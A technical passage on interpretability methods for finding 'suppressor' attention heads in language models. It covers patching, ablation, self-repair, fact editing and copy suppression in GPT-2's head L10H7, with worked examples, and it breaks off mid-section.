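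The results also depend on which words differ between the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead changed the first mention and the right name, almost every technique revealed all three. It is therefore worth trying several kinds of rewording for the Australia prompt.

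### Probability or logit difference

Probability is a poor measure for finding harmful heads because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they swapped the names and measured probability, a harmful head had to lower the right name's probability by about 2.7 percentage points to be detected, which was nearly all of the 3% it had in the corrupted run. L11H10 lowered it by only 2.2 points, so they missed this head using probability but detected it using the logit difference.

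Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the correct name's probability to 0.05%. Measuring probability then failed to detect heads L10H7 and L11H10, but measuring the logit difference still detected them.

The same problem affects repairs. If patching a head raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is less than one percentage point, though the log-odds have risen by 2.3. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, but they recommend computing several measures.

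### Single layers or windows

Patching several layers together can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in windows of three, five and ten layers, then compared each result with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The highest window effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

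The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone, and restoring them all also stops corrupted information from entering partway through. A large effect from a window is therefore evidence about the whole group. For example, if patching all twelve heads in layer 11 repairs the Australia prompt, the repair may not be due to any single head. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

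### Fast approximations

Patching every head is cheap in GPT-2 small but becomes expensive in large models with many prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $a_F$ and $a_S$ are a head's outputs in the failing and working runs, the estimated repair is

$$\text{repair} \approx (a_S-a_F)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_F}$$

The gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and the formula extrapolates linearly from it to estimate the effect of a full swap. Computing the estimates for all heads takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are.

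The approximation can fail badly. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared it with real patching of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the task with two names and found a correlation of 0.006. Their method, which replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing importance backwards, reached 0.956 with the same amount of computation. These figures are for MLP outputs, so they don't show how well either method works for heads.

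*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that reliability also depends on the model. In one robot-control model, GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated with real patching at 0.946. In another, π0.5, the approximation predicted its largest positive effect for one type of input change, but real patching gave a negative effect. Such an error would make a suppressor look like a helpful head. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier work that uses a few exact measurements to estimate the approximation's systematic errors and correct the remaining estimates. For a search among heads, the simplest safeguard is to patch every shortlisted head exactly, along with a random sample of the others to check for heads the shortlist missed.

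### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to change a model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects predict editing success, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

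The relationship may be weak partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at all the tested layers except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship with other editing methods and with goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing predicted success best when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely matches the tracing experiment. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

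These results show that tracing does not identify which layer to edit. They also weaken the reverse argument, that a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored. The tracing measurements can still be correct, because a state can carry a fact at one layer while an edit at another layer overrides it. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, but they still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that activation patching shows where a signal takes effect, which includes places that only route the signal or combine it with others.

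The same caution applies to suppressors. If patching shows that L11H2 lowers the model's score for "Canberra", changing L11H2's weights may be a worse repair than changing an MLP layer, especially if the head is useful on other prompts. An edit to L11H2 that makes the model answer "Canberra" doesn't prove the head caused the error, because editing almost any late component to raise that score enough would do the same.

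## Removing a head and checking the result

Patching L11H2 required a second prompt that the model answered correctly. Ablation needs only the failing prompt. If $D$ is again the right answer's logit minus its rival's, the score for head $h$ is

$$S_h = D(\text{run with } h \text{ ablated}) - D(\text{original run})$$

A head is a suppressor head on a stated set of prompts if its average score over that set is clearly positive. But the score also depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the head's output.

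### What to put in the head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several replacements for a component's output in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must pick the right one of two names. They ablated each head and MLP layer separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original predictions. Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces the output with a fixed vector trained to keep this change as small as possible.

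| Ablation | What replaces the output | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average output over the prompts | 33.0% |
| Resample | The output from another prompt, chosen at random | 17.7% |
| Optimal | A trained constant | 100% |

None of these four replacements carries information about the current prompt, so they all delete what the head contributed. If zeroing a head does nine times as much damage as replacing its output with a trained constant, most of that damage must come from the zeros themselves. Li and Janson call this extra effect spoofing, because the replacement gives later layers misleading input.

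Each method can put the model into a state it never normally enters. A head may never output exactly zero on real text, and an average over many prompts can be a vector that no single prompt produces. Resampling inserts a real output, but it may bring information about France into a run about Australia. The trained constant conflicts least with the rest of the network, but it may also be a vector the head never outputs.

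Optimal ablation is less suited to finding suppressors than these figures suggest. Li and Janson train the constant to reproduce the original model's predictions, which means reproducing its errors on prompts that it gets wrong, so the constant could keep part of the suppression in place. If the constant were trained on the right answers instead, it could learn to promote capitals by itself.

Mean ablation can also leave suppression in place. Take fifteen prompts about different capitals and an invented head that lowers city names relative to "the". Counting only its direct effect, the scores would be:

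| What the head does on each prompt | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers all fifteen capitals by 1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Lowers only the right capital by 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.93 |

If a head lowers the scores of all capitals on every capital prompt, its average output over those prompts lowers them too, so mean ablation leaves the effect in place. If zero ablation gives a much higher score than mean ablation, the head may have this constant effect, or the zeros may have disrupted the model. Averaging the head's output over ordinary text instead helps distinguish the two explanations, because replacing the output with that average can remove the effect without inserting zeros.

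The replacement also affects where factual recall seems to happen. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. They trained the constant to make restoration succeed, which may have raised the peak, but the training cannot explain the lower values elsewhere.

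### Choosing a head and testing it

Ablation scores, like patching results, need to be checked on held-out prompts. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a true score of zero, and their measured averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, the highest-scoring head would still score about +0.26. On new prompts, that head's expected score would be zero.

The new prompts should contain different facts, not just different wordings. If "The capital of Australia is" was used to select the head, "Australia's capital is" is not an independent test.

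The experimenter should then ablate other heads from the same layer in the same way, as controls. Removing any head from an early layer disturbs everything after it, so a random head from the last layer would be too weak a control. For a group of three heads, the controls should be random groups of three from the same layer. If several heads pass, the experimenter should also remove them together, because their combined score may not equal the sum of their separate scores.

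A higher logit difference doesn't guarantee more correct answers, so accuracy should be measured separately, on a test set that includes questions the model originally got right. On 100 questions, an ablation that corrects 12 answers and breaks 9 raises accuracy by only 3 points.

Finally, the experimenter should measure the loss on ordinary text, which is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. If removing the head raises this loss from 3.2 to 3.5, the model typically gives the actual next token about 26% less probability than before. A head with that effect helps the model predict other text, even if it hurts recall of capitals.

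### Three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 medium

*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, makes the boldest claim about suppressor heads and factual errors. The researcher zeroed heads L0H2, L0H4 and L0H7 together in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, and tested the model on facts, negation, counterfactuals and logic. The preprint reports that the logit difference rose by 0.40 to 0.85 across these four single-token tests. The researcher attributes this to the three heads causing "hedging", in which the model spreads probability over many tokens when it could concentrate it on the right one.

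These gains multiply the right answer's odds against its rival by $e^{0.40} \approx 1.5$ to $e^{0.85} \approx 2.3$, which may not be enough to change the output. In our Australia example, $D$ starts at −1.0, so "Canberra" has odds of 0.37 to 1 against "Sydney". The smaller gain would raise the odds to 0.55 and the larger one to 0.86, so "Sydney" would still be more likely. A third token such as "the" could also be more likely than both.

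Removing the heads also improved the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The error fell from 0.122 to 0.091, or from about 12 percentage points to 9. The error can also fall without any new correct answers. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time with an average confidence of 28%, raising its average confidence to 31% reduces the gap from 12 points to 9.

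A third result suggests a simpler explanation for the other two. With the heads removed, the entropy of the output fell by 2.4 to 3.8 nats, which is like choosing among 11 to 45 times fewer equally likely tokens. So the ablation may only sharpen the model's predictions. If it multiplied every logit by 1.5, a prompt with $D = +1.0$ would move to +1.5 and count as a gain of 0.5, even though the model already preferred the right answer. On a prompt with $D = -1.0$, the same change would make the error worse. The researcher could settle this with the preprint's data by reporting the gains separately for prompts on which $D$ started below zero.

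On these tests, the heads seem to reduce both accuracy and calibration. The calibration result is also evidence against the idea that the model trades factual accuracy for caution, because removing the heads should have made calibration worse if their hedging protected the model from overconfidence. Any benefit from the heads must therefore be on other text, which is why the loss on ordinary text matters here.

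About 67% of L0H2's effect reportedly passes through the residual stream to layer 11. That figure must refer to something narrower than the whole stream, such as one token position or the input to one component. Everything layer 0 contributes to the output passes through the residual stream at layer 11, so restoring the stream there at every position would account for 100% of the effect. The 67% figure doesn't show that layer 11 suppresses facts. All 23 later layers work on a stream that includes what layer 0 wrote, so zeroing three layer 0 heads could help the right answer in many indirect ways.

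The preprint also compares the three heads with random heads from layer 0 and reports that their effect is above the 99th percentile. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the researcher chose the three heads using the same prompts. Sixteen heads form 560 possible groups of three, and the best group on any set of prompts will outscore more than 99% of the others on that set.

No outside group appears to have published a replication. One version of the preprint relied on Mac hardware and listed a rerun on Nvidia's CUDA platform as future work. Another version reports that rerun for GPT-2, which makes a hardware fault less likely. The researcher also found a pair of heads in Mistral-7B, L0H22 and L0H23, with a similar effect, although another head opposed them on logic questions.

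### When later layers make up for a missing head

A low score is no easier to interpret than a high one, because later components can change their output in a way that offsets the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

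For a suppressor, the signs are reversed. Suppose a head directly lowers the "Canberra" logit by 1.3, but removing the head raises the logit by only 0.4. Self-repair is then −0.9, and an experimenter who relied on ablation alone would greatly underestimate the head's effect in the normal run.

Rushing and Nanda replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. It was common in later layers, though usually incomplete, and varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. A rise on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the removed head was suppressing the correct answer.

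Part of the compensation comes from components that had been cancelling the head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small groups of MLP neurons, which varied by prompt. Copy suppression can also produce it.

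The final normalisation also contributes. If ablation changes the scaling factor from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector slightly, so dividing by the new scale enlarges the remaining contributions. If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio of the old scale to the new is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. This drop is less than half the direct effect, even though no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

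Zero ablation affects the normalisation scale most reliably. On the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the ratio was above 1 for 100% of tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. A search based on single logits could mistake such a head for a suppressor. The logit difference is safer, since multiplying a difference of −1.0 by 1.02 barely changes it. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

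Self-repair also occurs when experimenters remove whole layers during factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less harm than its direct effect implied. They had expected at least as much harm, because later layers would also lose an input. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its support for the model's preferred answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less.

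In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing an attention layer that directly contributes 1.0 might lower the logit by only 0.3. The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which some researchers had suspected was the cause.

Removing one of the earliest layers had a large total effect, although those layers had almost no direct effect on the answer. If GPT-2 medium is similar, a large gain from zeroing three heads in layer 0 doesn't suggest that those heads directly suppress the right answer.

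Compensation also explains why the scores of single heads often fail to add up. For heads A and B, the mismatch is

$$I = S_{A,B} - S_A - S_B$$

where $S_{A,B}$ is the score for removing both. Two invented pairs of suppressors show how it can go in either direction:

| How the heads are related | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each suppresses more when the other is missing | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
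| B suppresses the answer only because of what A writes | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |

$D$ starts at −1.0. Removing either head of the compensating pair leaves "Sydney" ahead, but removing both puts "Canberra" ahead by 1.0. Adding the separate scores would have predicted that "Sydney" stays ahead by 0.4. Such compensation may be one reason single-head interventions do little for capital prompts in GPT-2 small. For the dependent pair, adding the scores would count the same effect twice.

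Some cancellation between layers happens without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, involves both attention and MLP layers, and occurs on nearly all tokens. When they changed how strongly a layer wrote to the residual stream, the next layer's reversal changed to match.

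In these models, a head that writes against an earlier layer's output may just be part of this routine correction, and need not specialise in suppressing facts or anything else. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the results for GPT-2 small.

### Switching off whole attention layers

If suppressor heads cause many factual errors, removing the ones responsible should make a model more accurate across a whole benchmark. Li, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, ran a coarse version of this test by zeroing all the heads in one layer at a time. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 500 questions from HaluEval, which includes both right answers and plausible false ones, and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies.

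| Model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | About 2 points better on TruthfulQA without layer 3; much worse without layer 12 or 16 |
| Gemma 2B | About 4 points better on HaluEval without layer 13 |
| Gemma 7B | Better on TruthfulQA without layer 3 or layer 23 |
| Mistral 7B | No gain on TruthfulQA from removing any tested layer |

The gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Four points on HaluEval is a net improvement of 20 questions out of 500, the best result among the nine layers tested in Gemma 2B. Suppose removing a layer changed the verdict on 100 questions, with each change equally likely to help or harm. The net result would have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best of nine layers would show a gain of about 3 points on average by chance alone. Li, Chi and colleagues ran each HaluEval setting twice, but on the same 500 questions, so the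 repetition doesn't remove this source of error.

Individual answers did change. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, Llama 2 replied that Georgia is the peach state. With layer 8 disabled, it correctly answered California. It seems to have replaced a familiar association with a less familiar fact. Gemma 2B's answer to "Where do all roads lead?" was also marked correct after it changed from "the same dead end" to "different destinations", but that change has little to do with recalling a fact.

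Li and colleagues conclude that early and late layers are most prone to convey false content, and that middle layers may hold factual knowledge. But zeroing a middle layer could also lower accuracy because that layer carries the subject or keeps the text coherent. The small gains are also weak evidence for suppressor heads, because a whole layer contains both helpful and harmful heads, and removing it can trigger the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed.

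### What a restored answer proves

If the model answers "Canberra" after an experimenter ablates L11H2, the head's normal output helped keep "Canberra" out of first place on that prompt. Repeating the result with a different replacement for the head's output makes it less likely that the replacement itself produced the answer. Repeating it on new facts shows that the effect extends beyond Australia.

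Even if removing a head corrects an error, the head's function may not be to suppress facts. Suppose L11H2 lowers "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" whether the prompt asks for Australia's capital or its largest city. It then causes an error on the first prompt but helps the model on the second. The head might lower rare names in general, or any city that earlier layers already predict. To find out which, the experimenter has to see when the head becomes active in ordinary text, which tokens it attends to, and what it writes to the residual stream.

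## Identifying what the head does: copy suppression in GPT-2

Researchers have answered these questions most fully for L10H7 in GPT-2 small. The head first stood out in the task with Mary and John, where the model should continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". L10H7 and L11H10 both reduce Mary's lead over John, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, closely resemble the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, but their effect has the opposite sign. To test what a head writes when it attends to a name, Wang and colleagues took the name's vector after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. When they flipped the sign of the OV matrix for the negative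 heads, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. So the negative heads lower the logit of almost any name they attend to.

It was unclear why training would produce such heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads help the model "hedge", so that its loss is lower when it is wrong. When they removed all three name movers, the negative heads worked less against "Mary", and L10H7 began to favour it. A head that simply opposed the right name would not have changed, so L10H7 must depend on what earlier heads write.

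### "All's fair in love and war"

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain this behaviour with a rule that has nothing to do with names in particular. Take the sentence "All's fair in love and war". When the model has read as far as "and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the prompt.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes against "love", which lowers its logit and lets "war" come out ahead.

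McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in a post about the work that the model predicts "love and love" without L10H7. The same steps explain the name task. Two of the name movers write "Mary" in layer 9, and L10H7 then attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers that prediction, though not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, L10H7 has much less to suppress.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head does this on ordinary text, using OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. In one text,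 about Adobe users who picked "easy-to-guess" passwords, the head lowers "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

### Testing the head's weights

That sample contains only cases where the head mattered a lot, so McDougall and colleagues also examined its weights, which don't depend on a choice of text. For the OV circuit they computed

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

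where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, whose output identifies a token to later layers of GPT-2 small better than the raw embedding does. Each column belongs to one token and gives the change in every logit when the head attends only to that token, leaving out normalisation. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that its own column lowers most. A random token would be in that group about 0.02% of the time.

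The result held reasonably well on real text. In 78.24% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most. Many of the exceptions in the weights are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

The QK test asks where the head attends when the model is predicting a given token. It uses

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

in which each row stands for a predicted token and each column for a token that might be in the prompt. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest value in a token's row is its own, so a prediction of "love" draws the head to "love" more than to any other word. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely looked for repeats of the current word might also pass. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using the representation of the current word as the query, and the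 match was much weaker.

Both tests use idealised input vectors that each hold information about only one token. They show what the weights favour, but the head's real inputs contain a mixture of information.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect on OpenWebText remained. The head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to. They kept the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that position, according to the logit lens, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining vector they kept only the part that points against the attended token's own unembedding row. The share of the effect explained is

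$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those with the reduced head, and $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the same average when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its mean. The result was 76.9%.

Restricting only which tokens the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Most of the loss therefore comes from restricting what the head writes. Some of it arises because the head also suppresses related words. In 42% of the cases with strong attention on real text, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but another token was lowered more. In 90% of those cases, the token lowered most was a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons",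 or the same word with a capital letter or a leading space.

The 76.9% figure overstates how completely copy suppression explains L10H7. Many other heads in layers 9 to 11 also scored above 50% on this kind of test, although L10H7 scored highest. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so if 23.1% of the divergence remains, the typical error in the logits is still about 48% as large as when the head is missing altogether ($\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$). Similarly, on a measure that doesn't square the changes, the reduced head preserved 45% of the absolute change in loss, measured token by token. It preserved 82% of the head's net effect on loss because many of the missing changes cancel in the average.

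### What makes the head attend

The least certain part of the explanation is the query, the input that determines where L10H7 attends. McDougall and colleagues say the main limitation of their project is that they do not deeply understand the query. For a long time they believed it was simply the predicted token's unembedding direction, because this fit their early experiments.

A direct test that computed the head's attention to each token using only that token's unembedding direction in the residual stream preserved just 25% of the head's effect. Including the directions of related words, and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token, raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. This limitation matters for studying factual recall, where the subjects and answers are usually names.

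The logit lens also gives an incomplete account of L10H7's behavior in the name task. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into a part along the unembedding row for the right name and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more than the parallel part to L10H7's preference for the right name, and they don't know what information it holds. A strong logit lens reading for a word in the prompt therefore makes copy suppression likely but doesn't predict its strength.

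### Compensation in the name task

Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair that follows when experimenters remove the name movers. Let $x_c$ be a later component's contribution to the right name's lead in the normal run, and $y_c$ its contribution after the removal. The share of self-repair due to that component is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

with the sum taken over all components after the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. They raise the right name's lead just by opposing it less. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' signal to these heads with one from sentences about other people, L10H7 attended only 8 percentage points more to the right name than to the wrong one, and L11H10 attended to both equally.

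Backup heads compensate differently. They attend less to the right name while the name movers promote it, and copy it once the name movers are removed.

L10H7 and L11H10 also compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. If an experimenter removes L10H7, L11H10 suppresses the word more, so the ablation score understates how much L10H7 was suppressing it.

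### A harmful head that lowers the loss

L10H7 meets the definition of a suppressor head on the name task, since removing it would increase the right name's lead, but it helps on ordinary text. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that ablating the head's direct path to the output raises the average loss by about 0.01. The model then typically gives the actual next token about 1% less probability.

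That average hides a great deal of harm. L10H7 makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves. This is less strange than it sounds, because the loss punishes a confident mistake far more than it rewards extra confidence in a right answer. Suppose a model with two possible outputs gives a copied word 99% probability, but the word is correct only 90% of the time. The average loss is

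$$-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47$$

A head that cuts the copied word's lead by 2.4 logits lowers that word's probability to 90%, and the average loss falls to 0.33. The model improves overall even though the head makes the correct answer less likely in nine cases out of ten. Anyone who tested the head only on those nine cases would conclude that it suppresses correct answers.

L10H7 does seem to make the model less confident in this way. It increases the entropy of the output, whereas most heads reduce it, and removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues don't claim this is why the head exists. The head could have formed to stop earlier layers from copying words too readily, with better calibration as a side effect.

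Removing L10H7 therefore makes the model more confident in "Mary", which it already preferred to "John" almost every time, but also introduces a different kind of error, in which the model writes "love and love".

### When copy suppression could hurt factual recall

L10H7 lowers the logits of words that are already in the prompt, and the answer to a factual question usually isn't. "The capital of Australia is" doesn't contain "Canberra", so copy suppression cannot lower that answer directly. The head is more likely to lower "Australia", which helps the model answer correctly, and the tests on capital prompts in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. The head is unlikely to stop "the" from replacing the city, even though the prompt begins with "The", because function words are among the tokens L10H7 suppresses least.

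Copy suppression can also suppress a correct answer that repeats part of the question. The capital of Luxembourg is Luxembourg, and the capital of Mexico begins with "Mexico". If earlier layers predict "Mexico", L10H7 should lower that correct prediction just as it lowers the incorrect "France" on the prompt about France. The head may also suppress related words, such as the answer "German" after "The official language of Germany is". These examples follow from the mechanism, but McDougall and colleagues did not test them.

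The prompt may also contain the answer, for example in a passage or a list of options. This complicates the usual checks on whether a model knows a fact. A multiple-choice question always contains the right answer, and a solved example sometimes does, so either could trigger copy suppression that the bare question does not. A false statement in the prompt could also cause the head to suppress the wrong answer.

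In all these cases the logit lens would show a real rise and fall, as the answer gains probability until layer 9 and L10H7 lowers it in layer 10. To test whether copy suppression is the cause, the experimenter can split the head's output by the position it reads from. If it is, most of the negative contribution should come from the earlier copy of the answer. That contribution should also largely disappear when a different word replaces that copy, even if the model still predicts the same answer.

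### Similar heads in other models

Copy suppression also explains why some heads work against induction, a behaviour that other researchers had found in random text. Many models contain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Barack Obama" has already appeared, these heads make "Obama" more likely after a second "Barack", whereas the opposing heads make it less likely. Across several families of models, the heads that opposed induction most strongly also tended to make the correct name less likely in the name task, and L10H7 ranked first on both measures. Both behaviours probably come from the same general rule, though they had looked specific to their tasks.

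McDougall and colleagues found such heads in models as large as Pythia-6B. The heads were weaker in Llama-2 7B and 13B, perhaps because larger models spread the work over more heads. On the name task, the Llama models' heads didn't divide into those that support the right name and those that oppose it. So L10H7 is a poor guide to what a single head in Llama does, and a factual failure in Llama need not involve a comparable head.

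### How suppression develops during training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traces suppressing heads through the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same name task. The Pythia heads suppress the repeated, wrong name ("John"), whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one. Removing the Pythia heads makes the models worse at the task, so they are not suppressor heads in the sense used for factual errors.

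For a period early in training, all three models tended to rank the wrong name above the right one. At step 2,000, the 160M model ranked the right name higher only 32% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. On nearly 99% of prompts, its top prediction at that step was neither name.

Dahiya and Blondin took the model from the end of training, replaced each head's output with an average, and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead. They then looked at the same head at the low point. Finally, they copied the head's trained weights into the low-point model and left everything else unchanged.

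| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second "John" at the low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Attention to the second "John" at the end | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Right name's lead at the low point (logits) | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same, with the head's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Right name's lead at the end | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
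| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |

A single head's weights were enough to make each model prefer the right name on average. The early models already favoured "John", so there was something to suppress, but the head had not yet learned to attend to that name.

Other heads had learned to copy by then. Dahiya and Blondin selected a group of heads that seemed to promote the wrong name at the low point, and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. This improved the right name's lead by 0.80 logits in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which is good evidence that they copy. One of these heads in the 160M model happens to be L10H7, so a head's number doesn't indicate its role in a different model.

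This order fits one of three explanations McDougall and colleagues had proposed, that suppression forms to correct excessive copying. But the order alone doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to develop, and Dahiya and Blondin leave the question open. Testing it would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression. Another of the three explanations was that suppression offsets a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia uses separate matrices.

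It is also unclear how closely these heads match L10H7. Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether they suppress predicted words across ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, several heads attend to the second "John" and help mainly by steering the name movers away from that name. L8H9 attends to the same place and three layers follow it, so part of its effect could also come from steering later heads. Its output does point strongly against "John", but the 160M model still preferred the right name 78% of the time without L8H9.

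## When the whole final layer lowers the answer

L10H7 mostly suppresses words already in the prompt, so it should have little effect on "Paris" after "The capital of France is". But the capital loses most of its probability in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Lv and colleagues tried to find the heads responsible, so their work is the most direct test of whether suppressor heads cause this kind of drop.

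### Blocking the two negative heads

On the 225 capital prompts that revealed the helpful heads L9H8 and L10H0, they replaced each head's output with its average and measured the direct effect on the capital as

$$\Delta\pi = \left(\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

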